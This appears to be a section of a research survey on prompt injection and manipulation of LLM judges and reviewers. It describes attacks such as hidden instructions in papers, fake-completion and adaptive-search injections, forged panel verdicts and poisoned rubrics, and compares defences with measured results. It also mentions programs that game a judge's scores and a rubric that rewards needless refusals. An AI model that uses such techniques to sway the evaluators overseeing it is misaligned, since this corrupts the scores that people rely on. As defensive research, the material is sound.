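### How much the known cases can tell us

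The manuscripts and court filings are a record of attempts that somebody noticed. The number of detected attempts depends on two unknown quantities:

detected attempts = all attempts × share detected

Searches found 17 papers with hidden instructions on arXiv in 2025. The total could be about 34 if the searches found half of the affected papers, or about 1,700 if they found 1%. The count also excludes manuscripts that authors sent to journals without posting them publicly.

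Crude attempts are also easier to detect. Brown searched for a word that often appears in prompt injections, and that search would miss an instruction in different words or another language. The Connecticut text left a visible gap on the page. If an author rewrites an abstract to please an AI reviewer, there is no hidden text to find, and the rewrite is hard to distinguish from one meant only to make the abstract clearer. The detected cases are therefore a poor guide to which methods people use most.

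The known cases of hidden instructions in papers reveal little about how often manipulation works. To find out whether an instruction changed a review, an investigator would need to know that an AI system had read the paper, and then compare its review with one it wrote of the same paper without the instruction. Nobody has published such a comparison for any of these cases. Laboratory tests show that hidden text can raise scores a lot on some models and hardly at all on others, but investigators usually don't know which model a reviewer used, if any.

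For the same reason, the cases can't show whether API-only judges are safer in practice than open-weight ones. The authors and Elliott used fixed text that required no access to a judge, and none of them is known to have tested the text on a judge first. A publisher could learn more by checking every manuscript it received over several months, including those it rejected, and counting how many contained hidden instructions. It could then run several AI reviewers on each affected paper, with and without the hidden text. The publisher would still miss attacks that leave no hidden text, but it would know what share of submissions contained hidden instructions, and the paired reviews would show how often the instructions worked on each model.

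## Tests of filters, prompt wording and panels of judges

Even with only API access to the judge, an operator can screen submissions before the judge reads them, change the judge's prompt, or combine the verdicts of several judges. Training the judge to ignore instructions in the submitted text requires access to its weights or the provider's cooperation.

### Eight defences on one task

Li and colleagues used RobustJudge to compare eight defences on translation tasks. Three are detectors, which block a suspicious submission before it reaches the judge. The first is a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole text. The second is a windowed version that checks five sentences at a time, so that a long ordinary text doesn't mask a short odd passage. The third, an LLM detector, is a second language model that is asked whether the submission is an attack.

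The other five change what the judge reads:

- **Re-tokenisation** splits the text into different tokens, which can break a string that depends on an exact sequence.
- **Delimiters** mark where the submission begins and ends.
- **A sandwich** repeats the judge's task after the submission.
- **A warning** tells the judge to expect manipulation.
- **A StruQ-style format** keeps instructions and submission in separate fields, and removes imitations of the field markers from the submission.

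None of the eight needs the judge's weights. The perplexity filters need token probabilities, but the operator can compute those with a small open model. Re-tokenisation is easiest for an operator who runs the judge, since an API customer controls the text but not how the provider splits it into tokens.

The table gives averages over six translation directions. Residual ASR is the share of attacks that still succeed with the defence in place. The no-defence row comes from adding each defence's residual ASR to the reduction the researchers report for it.

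| Defence | Residual ASR | Usefulness kept | Combined index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9 |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3 |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9 |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4 |
| Sandwich | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8 |
| StruQ-style format | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9 |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2 |
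| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6 |

For a detector, "usefulness" means the share of honest submissions it lets through. For the other defences, it means how well they preserve the judge's scores for unattacked answers.

Delimiters, warnings and sandwich prompts did not measurably reduce the attack success rate (ASR). It rose slightly, but by little compared with the variation between translation directions. The StruQ-style format reduced the ASR by 6.5 percentage points from its own baseline of about 66.3%, a slightly better result than its row suggests.

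Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks, but it also disrupted the judge's scores for honest work. A judge whose scores barely depend on the text is hard to manipulate, but it is also of little use for evaluation.

### Missed attacks and lost usefulness

The combined index is the average of the residual ASR and the lost usefulness:

index = ½ × [residual ASR + (100 − usefulness kept)]

For the LLM detector this gives ½ × (27.3 + 33.3) = 30.3, the best result of the eight. Leaving the judge undefended gives ½ × (59.7 + 0) = 29.9, which is slightly better by this measure.

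The difference means little because the detector's index had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the six directions, and the acceptance rates seem to come from very few honest texts. The averages and spreads for all three detectors match what five texts per direction, or 30 in total, would produce.

The equal weighting is a bigger problem because, for a detector, it amounts to assuming that half of all submissions are attacks and that missing an attack is as bad as blocking an honest submission. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 submissions are attacks. Without a defence, about 60 of them succeed. The detector cuts that to 27, but it also blocks about 3,300 of the 9,900 honest submissions. That is roughly 100 for every successful attack it prevents, too many for a journal or an examination board to accept.

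In reinforcement learning, by contrast, missed attacks can matter more than rejected good answers. Once a model has found a trick, most of its answers may be attacks, and throwing away a good answer wastes only some computing time. The detector beats no defence once residual ASR gets 51% of the weight. Re-tokenisation beats no defence at 62% and beats the detector at 78%.

The detector more than halved the attack success rate, so the index is a poor reason to call the defences useless. It does show that an operator has to estimate how common attacks are before choosing a defence.

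A newer detector, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, did far better on a different task. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that it flagged 99.31% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions in a system that turns people's opinions into a consensus statement. Part of the improvement probably comes from the better model, but opinions may also be easier to tell apart from injections than the material some judges read. An essay on computer security, for instance, might quote an injection to explain it, and a detector might flag the essay by mistake. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, which tests detectors for this kind of false alarm. Anyone installing a detector in front of a judge would want a similar set built from real submissions.

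### Filters that miss the same attacks

Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters separately and together. Their perplexity check used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and flagged text that was too predictable, too unpredictable or too uneven. A pattern filter searched for phrases common in injections. The third filter was a small classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter failed to detect.

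| Filter | Basic injection | Rare words | Misdirection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 45.3% | 38.2% | 52.7% | 58.4% |
| Pattern filter | 32.1% | 42.5% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| Classifier | 39.8% | 45.6% | 61.2% | 67.5% |
| All three | 18.5% | 22.3% | 35.6% | 42.1% |

Using all three filters clearly helped, but less than it would have if their misses were independent. In that case, 0.453 × 0.321 × 0.398 = 5.8% of basic injections would have got past all three, but 18.5% did. For adaptive search, the same calculation gives 25.1%, and the actual figure was 42.1%. The filters tend to miss the same texts, even though they work in quite different ways.

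About a third of basic injections got past the pattern filter, which is odd because the basic injection printed in the paper matches the first phrase on the filter's list except for a capital letter. Either the wording of the injections varied or the filter was case-sensitive, a flaw an operator could quickly fix.

An undetected attack may still fail to fool the judge. Maloyan's thesis reprints the adaptive-search evasion rates as attack success rates, which makes the filters look worse than the experiment showed. Adaptive search succeeded 58.6% of the time on average across the five judges. If detection and success were independent, about 25% of attacks would both pass all three filters and fool the judge, compared with the 42.1% that passed the filters.

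Maloyan and Namiot's results don't include how many honest texts the filters rejected. The number could be large, since the perplexity filters in RobustJudge blocked more than half of honest texts. Searching for hostile instructions also won't catch an answer that BITE has only restyled, because the answer contains no such instructions.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

The wording of the judge's prompt had a much larger effect than the delimiters and warnings did. Li and colleagues tested four open-weight judges with three widely used prompt templates and a fourth that they had optimised themselves. In this pairwise test, an attack again counted as successful whenever the judge did not choose the reference answer. The table shows the ASR for the fake-completion attack, which makes the judge's task look already finished.

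| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |

No existing template was safest for every judge. The Arena-Hard template was the least safe for Mistral-7B and the safest for Llama-3.1-8B, so an operator who switches models needs to retest the prompt.

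The researchers found the fourth template by coordinate ascent. Starting with Arena-Hard, they tried replacements for one component, such as the role or the criteria, while holding the others fixed, kept the version with the lowest ASR, and moved on to the next component. They ran three iterations with one judge (OpenChat-3.5), one attack (fake completion) and one language pair (Chinese to English). The search needs only the judge's verdicts, so it would also work through an API.

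The finished template instructs the judge to translate the text itself, compare both answers with its own translation, correct any errors, and explain its reasoning before choosing. The template does not mention attacks, and the ASR also counts ordinary mistakes, so some of the improvement could come from better judging in general. Running the same comparisons without an attack would show how much.

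Under the fake completion, Mistral-7B's ASR fell from 96.3% with Arena-Hard to 14.2%. Under the combined attack, the strongest in the researchers' earlier tests, it fell less, from 87.1% to 38.3%.

On OpenChat-3.5, the judge the researchers tuned their template on, it did worse than the Arena-Hard template they started from. The attack success rate (ASR) under the fake completion attack was 14.2% with their template and 3.3% with Arena-Hard. Averaged over three attacks, it was 6.1% and 2.1%. These results contradict their claim that their template consistently outperforms the existing ones. Presumably the new wording helped with Chinese to English but not with some of the other language pairs.

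An operator could also change the prompt's layout for every submission. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which varies the separators around untrusted text so that an attacker can't predict them. This addresses attacks like the null model's, which imitated a known layout, but it wouldn't hinder a submission that doesn't imitate the prompt.

Another option is to add more candidates. When OpenChat-3.5 had to pick the best of several summaries, the attacked summary won less often as the number of candidates grew, with the sharpest fall from two to three. Some of this decline is expected by chance, since a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked summary half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

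### How independent are several judges?

A panel sends the same submission to several judges and takes the majority verdict or the median score. Suppose an attack fools each of three judges 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, the attack fools at least two of them with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If an attack fools each of three judges 30% of the time, and always fools them together, it also fools the majority 30% of the time. The panel is then no more secure than one judge and costs three times as much. A panel can also be less secure than one judge. If the attack fools each judge 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time.

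Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n_eff = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

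All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. An operator doesn't know in advance which judge is best, but can find out by testing them on labelled examples.

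Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between model families and only about 0.05 higher within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Excluding one method that gave unstable results, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

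Kohli studied ordinary mistakes, and attacks might behave differently, since some transfer between models much better than others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to the adversarial case. It tested four safety judges against human labels on outputs from jailbroken models. Agreement among the judges was a poor sign of accuracy, since for some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and wrong. When all the other judges had failed, the remaining judge's accuracy typically fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed about the same. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it contains only outputs that a separate automatic judge had already called harmful. Most of the attacks also targeted the models that wrote the outputs, not the judges.

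### The panels that Maloyan and Namiot tested

Against this background, Maloyan and Namiot's results for panels are surprisingly good. The table shows the ASR for two of their attacks.

| Judges | Basic injection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 29.8% | 42.9% |
| Three, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Three, mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% |
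| Five, mixed | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven, mixed | 12.4% | 19.3% |

Maloyan's thesis reports that panels of five to seven judges gave a benefit of 47 to 55 percentage points over Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, seven judges lowered the success rate of adaptive-search attacks by only 23.6 points and used about seven times as much compute as a single judge. Three mixed judges were hardly better than Claude 3 Opus alone.

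The results for the larger panels are hard to reconcile with those for single judges. If the panel of five consisted of the five judges in the study, each as easy to fool as when tested alone, adaptive search would fool an average of 2.93 judges per attempt, the sum of their individual rates. An attack that doesn't fool a majority fools at most two of the five judges, so an average of 2.93 is possible only if adaptive search fools a majority in at least 31% of attempts, but the reported figure is 26.8%.

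Maloyan hypothesizes that this happens because an attack tuned to one model transfers only partly to the others, so the remaining judges can outvote the one it was made for. The thesis also notes that the classical argument for majority voting doesn't apply, because adaptive search fools the open judges more than half the time.

Basic injection is a fixed command that should affect each member of a panel as it does the same judge alone, so partial transfer can't explain its result. If the five judges failed independently, the panel's ASR would be about 49%, far above the reported 18.7%. The difference may come from how the researchers counted successes. The panel's median score could move by less than the 2 points needed for a success even when several members' scores moved by more, and the rules required at least 60% agreement for a decision. The study names only five judges, so it is also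 unclear which models made up the seven-judge panel.

The mixed panels beat the panel of similar models, which supports choosing judges that differ from one another. The size of the benefit needs an independent test, preferably one that reports each member's verdict on each attack.

Judges on a panel also need to vote before they see one another's opinions. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that forged verdicts attributed to other panel members misled judges of images. Refining the forgeries against a stand-in judge made them 1.28 times as damaging. The paper proposes collecting every judge's vote separately first. If a quoted opinion then contradicts the majority of the other members' separate votes, the system discards the quotation and returns to the judge's original verdict. This protects the vote from forgery but relies on the majority being right.

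### Models trained to separate instructions from data

The defences described so far leave the judge unchanged. StruQ, in its original form, also retrains the model. Its front end separates trusted instructions from untrusted data with reserved tokens, which it removes from anything an outsider submits. Developers then fine-tune the model on clean and attacked inputs to give the right response to the trusted instruction in both cases. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that changing the interface and retraining the model are difficult with API-only models. The version in RobustJudge left out the retraining, which may be why it achieved so little.

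SecAlign adds a bad example to each good one. In one training example, the trusted instruction asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish followed by an unrelated question. The preferred response, y_w, is the recipe, and the rejected response, y_l, answers the question. Training minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(y_w) ÷ π₀(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) ÷ π₀(y_l))])

where π is the probability that the model now gives a response to the attacked input, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, if the recipe becomes twice as likely and the other response half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

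Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that this training taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even one from the user, because SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. On a test of tool use, a model trained that way completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks. Putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also warns that this type of training can teach shortcuts that lead models to refuse harmless requests.

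The next table shows how often models followed injected instructions on two benchmarks. An attack succeeds if the response does what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Access | SEP | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | open-weight | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | open-weight | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign | open-weight | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | API-only | 37.4% | 0% |
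| GPT-5 | API-only | 52.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | API-only | 74.6% | 0.5% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the open and proprietary models are not directly comparable, because the proprietary models have their own hidden defences. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro looks almost immune on one and very vulnerable on the other. Still, an operator with the weights can evidently make an old open model more resistant to fixed injections than several newer proprietary ones.

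Customers of an API-only judge depend on the provider for such training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which sources of instructions take priority. With this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers released the training data, so operators of open-weight judges can use it too.

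The approach suits judges in one respect, because the operator always knows which text came from outside. The training also seems to help models read instructions without obeying them, which a judge has to do whenever an essay contains a command. On a task that required rephrasing commands instead of following them, Meta-SecAlign raised the success rate from 19.8% to 78.9%.

But none of these experiments measured the accuracy of verdicts. Attacks on judges also differ from the training examples, which inject unrelated questions that are plainly not part of the assigned task. An attack on a judge may instead demand a high score, and the judge's task is already to produce a score. *LocalAlign* (2026) trains models on injected commands that are closer to the intended task, which may suit judges better. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could reward an exaggerated abstract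 or an invented citation, since neither is an instruction.

### Attacks designed around the defence

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that attacks designed for particular published defences usually get past them. It gives success rates above 50% against eight defences in one study and above 90% against twelve in another.

Few of the tests described here were adaptive in this sense. Li and colleagues say they did not consider attackers who know the defence, either for their eight defences or for their templates. The near-perfect detector of injected opinions was tested on texts that nobody had tuned to evade it. Maloyan and Namiot's adaptive search adapts to the judge but not to the filters. It rewards texts that fool the judge and stay close in meaning to the original, but does not reward them for passing a filter. Maloyan and Namiot seem to have tested their panels on the same attacks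 as the single judges, though an attacker with access to a panel could use its combined verdict to guide a search.

*The Attacker Moves Second* explains that fixed collections of attacks make weak tests because a new defence only has to stop published attacks that worked on earlier models. The paper recommends using human attackers as well as automated searches, because people keep finding methods that the searches miss.

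Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign against an adaptive attack by running GCG on the defended models. On AlpacaFarm, the attack success rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.5% with fixed attacks to 47.1% with GCG. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rate with GCG was 20.7%. Both are well below the undefended rates of 98.1% and 87.0%, but the researchers conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

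Anyone can download the weights of these two defended models. If an operator trained a judge in the same way but kept the new weights private, attackers could not run a gradient search on it directly. They could still prepare suffixes on the public version, and these might transfer to the private one, as could happen with the hardened judges in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

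## Protecting the whole evaluation pipeline

Operators can also protect the pipeline around the judge by limiting what outsiders learn from it, checking documents and answers with ordinary software, controlling who edits the rubric, and having people audit some of the results. Most of these measures work with any judge, but the operator of an open-weight judge has more options.

| What the operator can do | Open-weight judge | API-only judge |
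|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | for as long as they keep the files | until the provider changes or retires it |
| Inspect logits | for every token | only if the API returns log probabilities |
| Retrain it on known attacks | yes | only through the provider's fine-tuning service, if there is one |
| Test it with gradient attacks | yes | no, only on a similar open model |
| Keep the weights from attackers | only by retraining privately | yes |
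| Benefit from undisclosed safeguards | no, they must build their own | possibly, but they can't inspect them |

An API customer who relies on undisclosed safeguards may learn that the provider has weakened one only when attacks start to succeed.

Cost and reproducibility also affect the choice of judge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used the open-weight Qwen3-32B because proprietary judges were costly at scale and harder to reproduce. Qwen3-32B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary grading, but the comparison included no attacks.

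### Secrecy and limits on feedback

| Measure | Hinders | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model | recreating the judge as a customer, gradient search on its weights | fixed injections, text that transfers between models |
| Secret prompt and rubric | imitating the prompt's layout, writing to the criteria | plain commands, many changes of style |
| Coarser scores | searches that build on small gains, copying the judge | attacks that work on the first attempt |
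| Delayed scores | trial and error before a deadline | attacks prepared on another model |
| Query limits | long searches, copying the judge | attacks prepared on another model |

Limits on feedback do little against attackers who test their attacks elsewhere. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker refines an injection over several rounds against a simulated AI reviewer, then sends the real reviewer only the finished paper.

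Pass/fail verdicts would give *JudgeStealer* less to learn from, because two answers that both pass tie. They also hide small signs of progress from a search, but a search may not need those signs. In Gozel (2026), *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, a language model wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two with the highest scores seeded the next batch. On one task, wrong programs with high scores appeared in the first batch. A run that reduced the judge's part of the score to pass or fail also went wrong from the start.

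Delaying results can greatly slow an attacker's search. BITE, which learns what style edits a judge rewards, uses 25 rounds of feedback, so it would take about six months if results arrived once a week. An attacker who can enter many versions at once needs fewer rounds, so the operator should also limit the number of entries. A limit of ten queries a day per account would stretch JudgeStealer's 600 queries to two months, but someone with 60 accounts could still finish in a day.

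None of this helps much when a model trains against the judge, because training needs a huge number of scores. Developers can instead keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the results. *AgentTune* (2026), which presents software for training AI agents, recommends its LLM judge mainly for this kind of separate evaluation, although its stated reason is that calling the judge during training is slow. The second judge needs different weaknesses from the first, which is hard to ensure. For example, models trained with small reasoning judges also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in their training.

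### What happens when the secret gets out

Kerckhoffs's principle, from 19th-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), later restated the principle and added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. OWASP, a software security organisation, applies similar reasoning to language models in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control.

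An LLM judge has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. If the model, prompt and rubric all leak, an attacker can test attacks as often as they like, and replacing the judge is much more work than replacing a password. Operators can still make the judge less predictable. *AgentTune* picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that a model can't adapt to one fixed wording. This is a modest obstacle, since the null-model attack was found by searching on reworded templates and also worked on the official one.

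In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML set hidden-phrase traps for reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Each paper's trap used two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. Reviewers could have known about the method for almost the whole review period and could easily have evaded it, but it still caught 795 reviews by 506 people.

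The random phrases are like a key in that someone who knows the method still can't guess a paper's pair. But the phrases are in the PDF, so a reviewer who knows to look can find and remove them. The organisers accepted that they might catch only the most careless reviewers. Secrecy is useful here because if the method leaked, fewer reviewers would be caught but nothing else would become less secure.

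Secrecy also harms people who aren't trying to attack the judge. Researchers can't reproduce a score if they don't know what judge and prompt produced it, and students have a fair claim to know the criteria for their marks. Reproducibility is already weak in this field. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for reproducibility as only beginning to emerge.

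One compromise is to keep the test items secret and publish the method. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they have not seen. A benchmark operator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the judge's prompt before a contest and the prompt itself afterwards. Entrants couldn't study the prompt in advance, but anyone could later confirm that the operator hadn't changed it. This only partly restores reproducibility for an API-only judge, because the provider may retire the model.

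### Comparing a document's text with its visible page

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, looks for hidden text in three steps:

1. Search the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten phrases typical of injections.
2. Make an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, and read it with optical character recognition (OCR).
3. Flag suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image.

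PhantomLint can detect white text, tiny text, text behind a picture and text outside the page, because its method doesn't depend on how the author hid the words. It found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

The perfect detection rate is probably too optimistic. Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching Google for common injection phrases, so hidden instructions with unusual wording were less likely to be included. The ICML organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the published versions. The authors may have removed them, or the tool may have missed them.

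In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) warn that many pipelines convert a PDF to plain text before checking it, which discards evidence such as the position and colour of the words. Their detector uses both the text and the structure of the file. On synthetic PDFs, it caught 971 of 973 injected files, while PromptGuard, a classifier that saw only the extracted text, caught about a quarter. Their detector also flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, a conference with 20,000 honest papers would have to examine 800 by hand, although real papers might cause fewer false alarms than test files made to resemble the injected ones.

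The detector did badly on some hiding methods that were not in its training data. When the instruction was hidden as an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers did not test attackers who know how the detector works. *Give a Positive Review Only* reports that such attackers substantially weakened the detection method it tested.

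An operator can give the judge only the text that OCR reads from the page, rather than trying to detect hidden text. This adds reading errors, especially in equations and tables. OCR can also sometimes read near-white text that people can't see, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference. The system used OCR to make the papers easier to process, but the model also received the original PDFs, so hidden text could still have reached it. The organisers had, however, limited what an attacker could gain from a successful injection. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. In a survey, only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

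### Checking answers without the judge

A program can check some answers without an LLM judge, by comparing a number with the correct one or by running submitted code on test inputs, preferably in isolation from the rest of the system. Persuasive wording in the submission can't change the result of such a check. *ACEA* (2026), which tests attacks on language models and defences against them, uses an exact match to decide the outcome when a test's designers have specified in advance what text would prove success. The LLM judge handles only what the match can't settle. The system records the match so that people can check the decision later.

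A simple rule can also limit the judge's score. *AgentTune* caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents it should draw on. This prevents an answer that ignores its sources completely from scoring high, but copying a few words from them would avoid the cap.

Executable tests catch only the errors they cover. In Gozel's experiment, half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch. The visible tests did not include such a case, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. The search produced these programs without any injection, by keeping whatever scored well.

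Gozel also had the judge solve the task first and then compare each program with its own solution. On the merging task, no wrong program got a high score in either run. On a task about reading durations, the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. An operator can check for this problem in advance by having the judge solve a few tasks with known answers, a check that cost pennies in this study.

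The tests need checking too. Gozel ran 16 deliberately broken programs through the hidden tests, and one passed. Two of the hidden tests also required behaviour that the task descriptions did not mention, though neither changed the counts above.

### Rubric changes that pass validation

Operators often revise a rubric and accept the new version if the judge still agrees with people on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (February 2026) that a harmful revision can pass this check. Their attacker edits only the rubric and sees only the judge's verdicts.

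The attack uses two labelled datasets, the benchmark and a target task that the operator doesn't check. A language model rewrites the rubric to correct a list of mistakes. The mistakes from the benchmark are real, but those from the target task are correct verdicts that the attacker has labelled as mistakes. The search keeps rubrics that do at least as well as the original on benchmark examples, then selects the one that does worst on the target task. The table shows the largest falls for Qwen3-14B, a pairwise judge.

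| Criterion | Benchmark accuracy | Target-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |

The paper reports these drops as 9.5% and 27.9%, but they are percentage points. An accuracy of 54.7% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The harmlessness rubric also lowered the accuracy of other judges, from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

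Reading the new rubrics would probably not have revealed the problem, since human evaluators tended to prefer them to the originals. In the paper's case study, the new harmlessness rubric treats a refusal as the safest answer, which sounds cautious but rewards a model for refusing harmless requests. The new rubrics also harmed models trained on the judge's verdicts. On the target tasks, a third judge preferred these models to ones trained with the original rubric only about 40% of the time.

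The model that rewrote the rubric was not told that some of the labels were false. Someone who supplies examples of a judge's mistakes might therefore corrupt a rubric without having permission to edit it. Operators should control those examples as carefully as the rubric itself.

Ding and colleagues tested three defences. For the harmlessness rubric, adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the fall from 27.9 to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three judges reduced it to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark made no difference for harmlessness but reduced the fall for helpfulness from 9.5 to 4.3 points.

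The attack depends on the operator having no labelled examples from the target task. An operator can check for a fall in accuracy by collecting some, keeping them from the rubric's editors, and running the old and new rubrics on the same cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, about 40 labelled comparisons would be enough for the harmlessness rubric and about 420 for the helpfulness rubric. These estimates treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, so fewer may be enough. People should also read the cases where the verdict changed, and someone other than the editor should approve the new rubric.

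### Replacing the judge

A new judge can change the scores even if the rubric and the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax, accessed through an API. It tested every step from one model to the next on four datasets.

Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 clearly improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On one of them, LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No new MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before. Although these tests measure accuracy on ordinary answers, they give an operator little reason to assume that an update will make a judge more reliable. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the answers.

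Before switching judges, an operator should run the old and new ones on the same answers, including known attacks. With an open-weight judge, they can keep the old version and repeat the comparison years later. With an API-only judge, they have to run the comparison before the provider retires the old model, and should save that model's full replies. Even then, they can't find out what the provider changed inside the model.

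The software that reads the judge's replies can also change a score. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which a very small model received 190 "correct" verdicts out of 200 and no "incorrect" ones. The program had searched each reply for the word "correct", which is also part of "incorrect". The researchers noticed the error because the result was impossible, and they had saved the model's answers, so they could grade them again without regenerating them.

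An experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which judges debated their verdicts, had a more dangerous flaw. If the program couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. An attacker whose answer came first could exploit such a rule by making the judge's reply unreadable. The researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how often the rule had applied. They recommend recording every raw reply and whether the program could read it.

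### Calibrating cheap scores on an audited sample

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small number of expensive, trusted labels to correct a cheap judge's scores. They first learn a function f that predicts the trusted label Y from the judge's score S, and optionally from other features such as the answer's length. The corrected average for a system is then

average of f(S) over all answers + average of [Y − f(S)] over the audited answers

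If the predicted labels average 0.70, but the audited labels are on average 0.05 lower than their predictions, the estimate is 0.65. To calculate this correction, the method predicts each audited label with a version of f trained without that label.

The second term also tests whether the old calibration still applies to a new system. If the term is clearly different from zero, the operator needs to recalibrate or stop reporting scores for that system. In a test of five systems on 4,961 prompts, the calibration failed for one deliberately designed to be unhelpful, whose true labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions.

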